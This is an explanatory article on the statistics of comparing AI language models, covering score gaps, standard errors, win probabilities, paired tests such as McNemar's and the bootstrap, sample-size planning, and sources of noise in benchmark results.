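# Score margins and win probabilities: how to tell whether one AI model is better than another

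## What "better" can mean: the size of a gap and the confidence that it is real

People compare AI language models mainly by their scores. Some scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions whose answers are usually marked right or wrong. Others come from people who see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A leaderboard converts many of these votes into Elo points, a rating scale borrowed from chess. The difference between two models' scores is the score margin, or gap. A measured gap is only an estimate, because other questions or voters would have produced a somewhat different number. Anyone who relies on a gap needs to know how large it is and, separately, how confident they can be that the higher-scoring model is really ahead.

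We can be confident that a gap is real even when it is very small. Suppose two models have been compared in 40,000 direct votes, and one is 5 Elo points ahead. That lead means voters prefer the leader's answer on 50.7% of prompts, or about 20,290 votes to 19,710. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about four times in a thousand, so luck is a poor explanation. But few users would notice the difference, because the leader's answer would win only about 507 of every 1,000 prompts.

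On a test of 30 questions, one model might get 18 right and the other 15, or 60% against 50%. A true gap of 10 points would matter to almost any buyer, but this one comes from a difference of only three questions. Two equally good models would show a gap at least as large, in one direction or the other, more than 40% of the time.

Published comparisons often give readers no way to tell these situations apart. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which a table prints the top score in bold and nobody tests it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks from the research literature, found that statistical testing was rare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 16% of those benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. An untested gap may still be real. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public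 ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, five passed a significance test that allowed for all 36 possible pairings, and three failed.

### From a score to a z-score

On a right-or-wrong test the score s is the share of the n questions that the model answers correctly. Its standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, due to chance:

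standard error of a score = √( s(1 − s) / n )

For 18 out of 30, s is 0.6 and the formula gives 8.9 percentage points; for 15 out of 30 it gives 9.1. The gap inherits the uncertainty of both scores:

standard error of the gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

The standard error of the gap is 12.8 points. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, 10 / 12.8, or about 0.8. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, here from −15 to +35 points. Over many repeated studies, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true gap. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were actually equal. Here it is 0.43.

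The formula for a single score is enough for the votes, because each vote already compares the two models. With s = 0.507 and n = 40,000, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points. The leader's share is 0.72 percentage points above an even split, so z is about 2.9, and the 95% interval for the lead is about 1.6 to 8.4 Elo points.

The formula for the gap treats the two scores as independent, which is all one can do with only the totals. If both models answered the same questions, the question-by-question results usually allow a more sensitive test. The ±1.96 rule is also an approximation that becomes less accurate on short tests. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals built this way on 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. A model that answers all 30 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero,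 as if its true accuracy were known exactly. For 18 out of 30, the Wilson interval, which the paper recommends for single scores, is 42% to 75%, compared with 42% to 78% from the simple formula, but no choice of formula makes the 10-point lead enough to show that one model is better.

Because z is the gap divided by its standard error, neither z nor the p-value shows how large the gap is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two trials with the same observed difference, 3, but standard errors of 2 and 1. Their p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. Even people with statistical training sometimes take a significant result to mean a large effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies, one of which asked 418 academic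 psychologists in Spain whether a statistically significant result implies an important effect. About 35% said that it does.

### Three numbers that go by the name "win probability"

A statement such as "model A has a 78% chance of winning" is ambiguous, and the possible meanings differ enough to change a decision.

"Better" may refer to the win rate, the share of single prompts on which people, or an automated judge, prefer A's answer. In the vote example this is 50.7%. Collecting more votes measures the win rate more precisely but doesn't push it towards 100%. The win rate is also an average over prompts, so it can hide differences between them. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compares two models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts. In one run, A won on 41 of them, which makes the models look interchangeable. Repeated answers to every prompt showed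 that A wins with a probability above 0.75 on 23 prompts, B does so on about 20 others, and neither wins consistently on the rest. A user whose work resembles those 23 prompts has good reason to choose A, whatever the overall win rate.

Another candidate is the resample share, which is the fraction of times A comes out ahead when the test questions are redrawn many times with replacement (the bootstrap). With scores of 18 and 15 out of 30, redrawing each model's results separately puts the leader ahead in about 74% of redraws and produces a tie in another 8%. This measures how easily the lead would vanish with a different draw of questions. Researchers often convert bootstrap redraws into a p-value. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), for instance, uses 1,000 redraws to derive one-sided p-values, which count only gaps in the observed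 direction.

Most readers want the probability of being ahead, which is the probability, given the data, that A's true score is higher than B's. Calculating it requires both the test results and a prior, a statement of which true scores were plausible before anyone ran the test. Bowyer and colleagues show the simplest version. They treat every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible at the start, update on the answers, draw many plausible pairs of true accuracies, and calculate the share in which A's is higher. If A gets 18 of 30 questions right and B gets 15, the result is about 78%.

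The probability depends on the prior. Suppose an evaluator knows that the models are close relatives and believes, before the test, that the true gap has about a two-in-three chance of being under 5 points either way (a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5). The same 30 questions then give a probability of only 61%. With 40,000 votes, the choice of prior hardly matters. The flat prior gives 99.8%, and a similarly sceptical one gives practically the same.

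One minus the p-value is different from all of these numbers. In the 30-question example it is 57%, while the resample share is 74% and the probability of being ahead is 78%. If the models tie at 15 out of 30, the p-value is 1, because every possible gap is at least as large as zero. One minus the p-value is then 0, even though A could still be the better model. Greenland and colleagues explain that the p-value is calculated by assuming the hypothesis under test is true, so it cannot also be the probability of that hypothesis.

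The error may survive because a similar formula is correct. Stephens (2023) shows in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* that if the prior is roughly flat over the range the data leave open, the one-sided p-value equals the probability that the observed lead is in the wrong direction. The probability of being ahead is then one minus half the two-sided p-value. Here that is 1 − 0.43/2, or 78%, in line with the direct calculation. For the 40,000 votes, the wrong formula gives 99.6% and the right one 99.8%, so the error is harmless in that case.

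The relation holds only if an exactly zero difference is not a serious possibility in its own right, a condition that *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* traces to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. That seems reasonable for two separately trained models, but it may not be for a model and a copy with one minor setting changed. If the condition fails, a false positive is much more likely. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates that a result with a p-value close to 0.05 has a 26% chance of being a false positive if a real effect was as likely as not beforehand, and a 76% chance if the prior probability of a real effect was only 10%.

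### Large, small, established, doubtful

The size of a gap and the confidence that it is real vary independently, so a measured gap can fall into any of four cells. How big a gap must be to count as large depends on the decision, but the examples here differ enough in size for most purposes. The example in the bottom right cell comes from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025).

| | Well established | Poorly established |
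|---|---|---|
| Large gap | 1,800 of 3,000 against 1,500 of 3,000: 10 points, z about 7.8, interval 7.5 to 12.5 | 18 of 30 against 15 of 30: 10 points, z about 0.8, interval −15 to +35 |
| Small gap | 5 Elo points on 40,000 votes: a 50.7% win rate, z about 2.9, interval 1.6 to 8.4 Elo points | 52 of 100 against 50 of 100: 2 points, z about 0.3, interval −12 to +16 |

A larger sample moves a comparison from the right column to the left without changing the true gap. In the top row, both cells have scores of 60% and 50%, but the left cell has a hundred times as many questions. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it is a tenth as large in the left cell (1.3 points instead of 12.8), and the z-score is ten times higher. With only 400 votes, the 5-point Elo lead would have a z-score of about 0.3. For the same reason, a long enough test will make any nonzero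 true gap significant, however trivial.

Unlike the true gap, the measured gap can vary, and on a short test it can vary a lot. *WordPolo* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, reports results for the same models on 50 puzzles and on 1,500. On 50 puzzles, GPT-4.1 solved 42% and Qwen 3, with its reasoning mode off, solved 36%. That lead of 6 points looks small and doubtful, with a z-score of about 0.6. On 1,500 puzzles the scores were 35% and 18%, a lead of 17 points with a z-score near 11. The two results are consistent, because the interval for the gap on 50 puzzles ran from about −13 to +25 points, which includes 17. A reader who took "not significant" on the short test to mean that the models were about equal would have been badly wrong.

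### Which questions the score stands for

These calculations treat the test questions as a random sample from all the questions that might have been on the test, which Miller calls a "super-population". A model's true score is the score it would get on all of those questions. The standard error describes how far its score on a random sample of n questions is likely to be from the true score.

Suppose that in the case of 52 against 50, each model always gives the same answer to the same question. The model with 52 is then certainly better if only these hundred questions matter. But if they stand for a wider skill, the lead is weak evidence that the model is better at it, because another hundred questions of the same kind could easily reverse the result. Wang distinguishes data noise, which comes from which questions happen to be in the test, from prediction noise, which comes from a model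 giving different answers to the same question. Someone interested only in a fixed list, such as the published questions of a driving test or a few famous open problems, can ignore data noise, but nearly everyone else has to count both.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy", on the exact questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy", on the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two analysts could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same results and both be right, if one was asking about the test questions and the other about the broader universe.

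The standard error assumes that questions were drawn at random, but benchmark builders often do not choose them that way. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions were easy to get. *WordPolo* may be an example of the trouble this can cause. Qwen scored 36% on the 50 puzzles, more than three standard errors above its 18% on the full set, and chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Related questions are another problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this with real model results, the standard error on DROP tripled.

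A new test's questions can also come from a different population than the one they are meant to match. GSM-Symbolic rewrites 100 school maths problems from an older benchmark, GSM8K, with new numbers, and most models scored lower on the rewritten versions. The GSM-Symbolic paper suggested that the models had seen the old problems in training. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, found another possible cause. In the one template it examined, the new numbers were bigger. The original problem had 62 toys, and the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. For the small model Phi-3.5-mini, the post estimated that the harder arithmetic alone would lower the score on that problem by about 4.5 points, while the model's overall drop was 5.9 points. A standard error can't reveal this mismatch, because its formula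 assumes that both sets of questions come from the same population.

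## Before the test: the smallest gap that matters and the number of questions needed

Before comparing two models, evaluators have to decide how large a gap would change their choice. This smallest difference that matters depends on the costs of the decision. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests a month and each wrong answer costs $5 to fix. One percentage point of accuracy is then worth $500 a month. If the better model costs $1,500 a month more to run, it needs a lead of 3 points to cover the extra cost. Cost differences can be large even when the model stays the same. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) compared coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit files and run code. At list prices, the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run with one agent and $1.86 with another.

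A significance test can't determine how large a gap has to be to matter. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A has a 60% chance of being right, the same on every question, and model B has 61%. If each model answers every question once, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so a 1-point lead is too small to detect. If each model answers every question about 375 times, the test would detect the lead four times out of five. More answers could make the p-value arbitrarily small, but B would still be only one point better. If each model instead gave its majority answer to each question, both would score 100%. Wang concludes that a comparison needs a separate standard for how large an effect has to be.

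The flight-delay experiment of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka is a real example of this. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Over 52 runs with each of three agents, a larger model scored 0.9 points higher than a smaller one, which is 7.1 standard errors from zero. Yet when one run of each was compared, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time. The larger model's lead is almost certainly real, but a team could reasonably decide that it is too small to pay for.

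The planner also has to say how often the test should find a gap of the chosen size. This probability is the test's power, and the usual target is 80%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that the test would find that often. A test is long enough if its minimum detectable difference is no larger than the smallest difference that matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises keeping the two apart from the design stage, since one describes the test and the other the decision. (An equivalence test, which can show that two models are close enough, needs the same threshold.)

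### What repeated answers can and cannot do

On each question i a model has some long-run chance x_i of being right. A single answer scores 1 or 0, which is that chance plus a random deviation. Miller shows that the variance of the test score (the square of its standard error) splits in the same way:

variance of the score = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] ) / n

Var(x) measures how much the chances differ between questions. It produces data noise, because a different draw of questions would contain a different mix of easy and hard ones. E[σ²] is the variance of a single answer, x_i(1 − x_i), averaged over the questions, and it produces prediction noise. Using more questions reduces both kinds of noise.

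Now let the model answer each question K times, and score each question by the average. All K answers share the same x_i, so averaging leaves the first term alone. Their random deviations are independent, so the variance of their average is a K-th of what it was:

variance of the score = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

In Miller's illustration, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, four cuts it by half, and six cuts it by five ninths. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, so the standard error never falls below 58% of its original size. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without written reasoning, an evaluator can reach that limit by using the model's probability for the correct option as the score.

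The analyst must average the scores for each question first, then compute the standard error across the n question averages. Thirty questions answered ten times each still count as 30 questions, not 300. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives an extreme example in which two models repeat the same answers on every rerun. The reruns add no information, but an analyst who counted them as new questions could bring the p-value as close to zero as they liked by adding more.

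Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove prediction noise. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each word a model produces, and at zero the model should always choose its most probable option. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it gets every question with a chance above one half right and every other question wrong. This removes the prediction noise but triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, which was the total variance of a single answer before the change. The evaluator gains nothing, and averaging repeated answers no longer helps. The score can also change. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it rises from 67% to 75%, and the variance between questions grows about fivefold.

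Measurements support this. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found mostly prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and mostly data noise at 0.2, with about the same total. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models with two agent programs at two temperatures, ten times each, on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. For one combination, temperature zero lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4% and left the spread between runs unchanged. Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because rounding and batching in the hardware introduce small differences. On one task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and differed at the 94th. One run put its patch in the wrong place and failed,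 while the other fixed the problem.

### The sample-size formula

For two models that answer the same questions, Miller gives the number of questions needed as

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

- δ is the true gap the test should be able to detect, written as a fraction (0.03 for 3 points).
- α is the accepted risk of a false positive when the models are equal. For 5%, z_α/2 is 1.96.
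- β is the accepted risk of missing a true gap of size δ. For 20%, which means 80% power, z_β is 0.84.
- ω² is the data noise in the gap, Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B). It is small when both models find the same questions hard, which is also why the standard error of a paired comparison is usually smaller.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' average prediction noise, and K_A and K_B the number of answers each model gives per question.

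Miller's first example is a test designed to detect a gap of 3 points, with ω² = 1/9 and no prediction noise. The square of the sum of the two z-values is 7.85, so n = 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.0009, or about 969 questions. This result is the basis for the advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions.

The inputs behind that number are worth checking before reusing it. The 1/9 is meant to describe two models whose chances are spread evenly and have a correlation of 0.5, but the definition of ω² gives 1/12 in that case, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The assumption of no prediction noise affects the result much more. If each model answers every question once, with σ² = 1/6 for each, the bracketed sum grows from 1/9 to 4/9, and the same 3-point gap requires 3,876 questions.

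When the number of questions is fixed, the formula can be turned round to give the minimum detectable difference:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √( ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / n )

The second example has 198 questions, with ω² = 1/9 and σ² = 1/6 for both models. Miller reports that going from 1 to 10 answers per question cuts the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The formula gives 13.3 and 7.6; the published figures fit 200 questions.) Even 7.5 points is too large for the company that needs to detect a 3-point gap. With one answer per question, the test would detect a true 3-point gap only about 10% of the time. A measured gap would have to be at least 9.3 points to be significant, so any significant result in favor of the better model would overstate its lead at least threefold.

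The same assumptions give these approximate numbers of questions for 80% power:

| True gap to detect | 1 answer per question | 10 answers per question | No prediction noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 34,900 | 11,300 | 8,700 |
| 2 points | 8,700 | 2,800 | 2,200 |
| 3 points | 3,900 | 1,260 | 970 |
| 5 points | 1,400 | 450 | 350 |
| 10 points | 350 | 110 | 90 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. By the table's figures, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 3,900 answers per model if every answer is to a new question, but 12,600 if each model answers 1,260 questions ten times each. New questions are therefore the better choice where they exist, and repeats make sense when the supply of questions is fixed or new ones are expensive to write.

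The variances have to come from a pilot or from earlier results in which models answered each question several times. The variance of the question averages includes 1/K of the prediction noise, which the analyst has to subtract to estimate ω². On MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, Wang found that without this subtraction, the estimated data noise of a gap was off by about 70% with five answers per question, and adding questions did not fix the error. Because a pilot gives only rough variances, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends adding a margin.

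The n in the formula also counts independent questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much this matters by drawing 100 problems at a time from GSM-Symbolic, where many problems share a template. The standard deviation of a small maths model's score from draw to draw was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten versions each.

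The textbook correction multiplies the required number of questions by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between sources. In Qiu's pilot data ρ was 0.74, so with ten versions per template the design effect is 7.7, and 100 such problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Clustering matters much less in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. There ρ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random. The public results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict this loss for a typical new one. These values of ρ are for individual models' scores. Comparing two models requires ρ for the question-by-question difference between them, which could be higher or lower.

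### How noisy real tests are

Miller's variances are plausible but invented. In late 2025 Wang measured real ones, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. For each pair of models on a test, Wang estimated how much data noise and prediction noise the gap between them contains, leaving out pairs more than five standard errors apart because their order is already clear. On MATH500, each model had answered each question about 1,000 times, so Wang could separate the two kinds of noise. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has only one attempt per task, so Wang could measure only the total noise.

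The smallest gap that can be detected on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, depends heavily on the analysis. The first two columns of figures, from Wang, give the gap at which a result becomes significant for models that solve about half the problems. A test would miss a true gap of exactly that size half the time, so the last column converts the standard errors into minimum detectable differences at 80% power.

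| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

(Without rounding, the 12 would be 10.8.) Pairing and averaging help so much more together than separately because each removes noise that the other leaves in place. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the two models share, and averaging removes the luck in each answer.

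On MATH500, the prediction noise in a gap was about twice the data noise, measured as standard errors. Prediction noise therefore makes up about four fifths of the variance, and unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by a little more than half. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about six to one for two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model). Averaging 36 answers per task would then shrink the standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer size. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised the z-score in that comparison from 1.7 to 3.5. But models this closely related tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so two unrelated models would probably gain less.

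A published agent score often rests on one run. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks, its highest and lowest scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These counts treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they cover only prediction noise. A claim about software tasks in general must also allow for the choice of tasks, which requires more runs, more tasks or a larger gap. A team with a single task of its own can't average over questions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting the differences they observed between agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each, and comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination of agent and model ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

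Wang lists exceptions to the general pattern. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance behave more like independent guessers, so pairing helps less. Two results on SWE-bench Verified were outliers because one system had applied a fixed filter to its earlier answers instead of making a fresh attempt. Llama models run with the vLLM software varied less between answers than expected, which Wang attributes to faulty settings. All the measurements come from tests marked right or wrong, and none account for questions that are related to each other.

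An evaluator who averages scores also chooses one meaning of "better". Suppose A has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while B always solves the same half and never solves the rest. B averages 50% and A averages 10%. But if a program can check solutions, as with formal proofs, A will eventually solve every problem with repeated attempts, while B will stay at 50%. Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, and a score based on many attempts where a reliable checker exists.

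### Variation that more questions do not remove

Adding questions reduces every source of noise described so far, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a choice that applies to the whole test, such as prompt format. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models on maths problems. Models trained to follow instructions scored lower when the evaluators left out the chat template, the standard markers around each message. Scores also fell when a tight limit on output length cut solutions off before the answer.

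The same study ran identical models on five computing clusters with different hardware, and scores on AIME'24, a 30-question maths contest, differed by up to 8 points. Some of that difference was chance. Single runs of these models had standard deviations of around 6 points, so an average over ten runs has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Five such averages would typically span more than 4 points by chance, even on identical hardware.

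Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* provides cleaner evidence. The company ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six settings for memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest limit (p < 0.01). Under the strictest limit, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, such as the system killing a program that briefly used too much memory. Tripling the allowance reduced this to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, since most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra resources let the agent solve tasks it could not solve before.

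Running both models under the same limits removes only part of the problem, because a memory limit can decide which model wins. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many software packages and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others write the necessary maths themselves and succeed. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points on agentic leaderboards until the configurations are documented and matched.

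Time limits work the same way, since a slow model can fail a task that it would have finished with more time. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed the method from Anthropic's experiments by running the tasks with generous resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. They also gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

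A researcher who claims that one training recipe beats another must also account for variation between training runs, because the same recipe gives a different model each time. A buyer comparing two finished models can ignore this variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the lowest-scoring run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The 7.7-point range between runs was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been interpreting.

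The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points. If two recipes both vary that much and a researcher trains one model with each, training alone gives the gap between the models a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The minimum detectable difference then can't fall below about 17 points, however long the test is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both were beyond their budget. The 4.4 is a weak estimate because it comes from only three runs, one of which partially collapsed, and other projects report smaller standard deviations. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained a small model on five subjects, most standard deviations over three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, though one reached 6.9. Even with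 standard deviations of 1 to 3 points, the minimum detectable difference between single runs would be at least 4 to 12 points.

A researcher who can't afford many training runs can roughly estimate this noise from how much the score changes between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 small models, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, the noise from both sources closely tracked these changes between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). As a control for its three near-identical training runs, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) scores one of the finished models twice on every benchmark, which shows how much of the spread between runs comes from the test itself.

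## Testing a gap when both models answer the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, a hard set of questions lowers both scores but leaves the difference between them mostly unchanged. In Wang's example, one student scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's. The first student may just have had easier questions. The 10-point difference would be stronger evidence that the first student is better if both had taken the same exam.

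To use this, the analyst works with the difference on each question. Let a be model A's score on a question and b model B's, each 1 or 0, and let d = a − b. Then d is 1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right, and 0 where the models agree. The gap is the average of d over the n questions, so its standard error is that of any average:

paired standard error = √( Var(d) / n )

Var(d) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

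The covariance is positive when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. An analyst who combines two separate error bars uses the first two terms and leaves out the third. If both models have the same variance and their question scores have a correlation of r, pairing cuts the variance of the gap by the fraction r. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, the same reduction as doubling the number of questions. (Miller gives the reduction as a third in this case, because of the same error that produced the 1/9 in the sample-size example.) Pairing doesn't change the variance when the correlation is zero. If the correlation is negative, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to use.

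The question-by-question results are not strictly necessary. Anyone who knows the correlation can calculate

paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

and for this reason Miller asks researchers to publish r alongside the scores. Few do.

*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports both separate and paired intervals for the same models. One model, TGTree, was trained on text with its grammatical structure marked. Another, Pause-2, was trained on text with two meaningless filler tokens after every ordinary one. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, TGTree scored 63.5% (interval 62.6 to 64.5) and Pause-2 scored 64.5% (63.5 to 65.4). Pause-2's lead is 0.9 points. Combining the two separate error bars gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 1.3 points, so the result is compatible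 with no difference. The paired interval for the lead runs from 0.2 to 1.7 points, which excludes zero, with a p-value of 0.014.

Pairing helped much less on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, narrowing the margin of error on the gap from about 2.3 points to 2.1. The published intervals imply that the two models' question-by-question scores had a correlation of about 0.7 on HellaSwag and 0.15 on BoolQ.

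A paired standard error applies only to the two models being compared, so it can't serve as a general error bar for either one. Wang gives the example of a leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed baseline. Two nearly identical models may each differ from the baseline on many questions, so both get wide intervals. But they differ from each other on very few questions, and a direct comparison could easily separate them.

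### One gap, three levels of confidence

Suppose A answers 315 of 500 questions correctly (63%) and B answers 300 (60%). Each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 3.1 points and a z-score of 1.0.

The paired result depends on how the 15-question lead came about. Let w be the number of questions that only A gets right and l the number that only B gets right. These are the discordant questions, and they are all the analyst needs:

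paired standard error = √( w + l − (w − l)²/n ) / n

Three sets of results with exactly the same two scores give three different answers:

| Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Both wrong | Correlation | Standard error of the gap | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 295 | 180 | 0.90 | 1.0 points | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| 40 | 25 | 275 | 160 | 0.73 | 1.6 points | 1.9 | −0.1 to 6.1 |
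| 100 | 85 | 215 | 100 | 0.22 | 2.7 points | 1.1 | −2.3 to 8.3 |

McNemar's test makes the reason easier to see. If the models were equally good, each discordant question would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. In 25 tosses, chance typically moves the balance between heads and tails by about 5, so a balance of 15 is remarkable. In 185 tosses, chance moves it by about 14, and 15 is ordinary. The test statistic is

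z = (w − l) / √(w + l)

which gives 3.0, 1.9 and 1.1 again, with p-values of 0.003, 0.063 and 0.27. (It omits the small term (w − l)²/n because it assumes that the true gap is zero.) The exact version of the test replaces the normal approximation with the binomial probabilities of the coin tosses. Its p-values are slightly higher, at 0.004, 0.083 and 0.30.

The number of questions on which the models agree doesn't affect McNemar's test. If one model alone is right on 40 questions and the other alone is right on 25, the p-value is 0.063 whether the benchmark has 500 questions or 5,000. But the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.3, so a report should always give the gap alongside a McNemar p-value.

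Real results show the same pattern. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested each of six models on French questions both in their original form and with typing errors, missing accents or missing apostrophes. On the 3,360 test questions with heavier editing, Qwen3-14B lost 1.31 points of accuracy and Gemma-3-4B lost 1.34. After a correction for the number of comparisons, Qwen's loss was significant but Gemma's slightly larger loss was not, probably because the edits changed more of Gemma's answers, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

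### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test works only for answers marked right or wrong. Machine-translation researchers needed a different test because their usual measure, BLEU, is computed over a whole test set rather than by averaging separate sentence scores. It measures the overlap between a system's output and human reference translations. *Statistical Significance*, a page from a survey of translation research, explains that BLEU has no analytical formula for significance, so researchers turned to resampling. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, described bootstrap methods and concluded that even 300 sentences might be enough to establish that a difference was real.

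The procedure for two models is as follows:

1. Make a table with one row for each question and one column for each model. If the models answered each question several times, enter the averages.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement. Some rows will come up more than once, and about 37% won't come up at all.
3. Calculate both models' scores on the rows drawn, and subtract one from the other. For a measure such as BLEU, recalculate it from scratch on the drawn set.
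4. Repeat the draw 1,000 to 10,000 times and keep every gap.

Each draw must use the same rows for both models, because drawing separately for each model loses the pairing. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, where the paired z-score was 1.7, separate redraws often put the weaker run ahead.

The standard deviation of the redrawn gaps is the standard error, with no further division. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* prints a formula that divides this standard deviation by the square root of the number of redraws. With that formula, an analyst could make a result look as precise as they liked just by adding redraws. The standard errors in the paper's results tables look too large to have come from that formula, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

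For a plain average, the bootstrap gives nearly the same standard error as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. It is still popular, and people interpret its output in different ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

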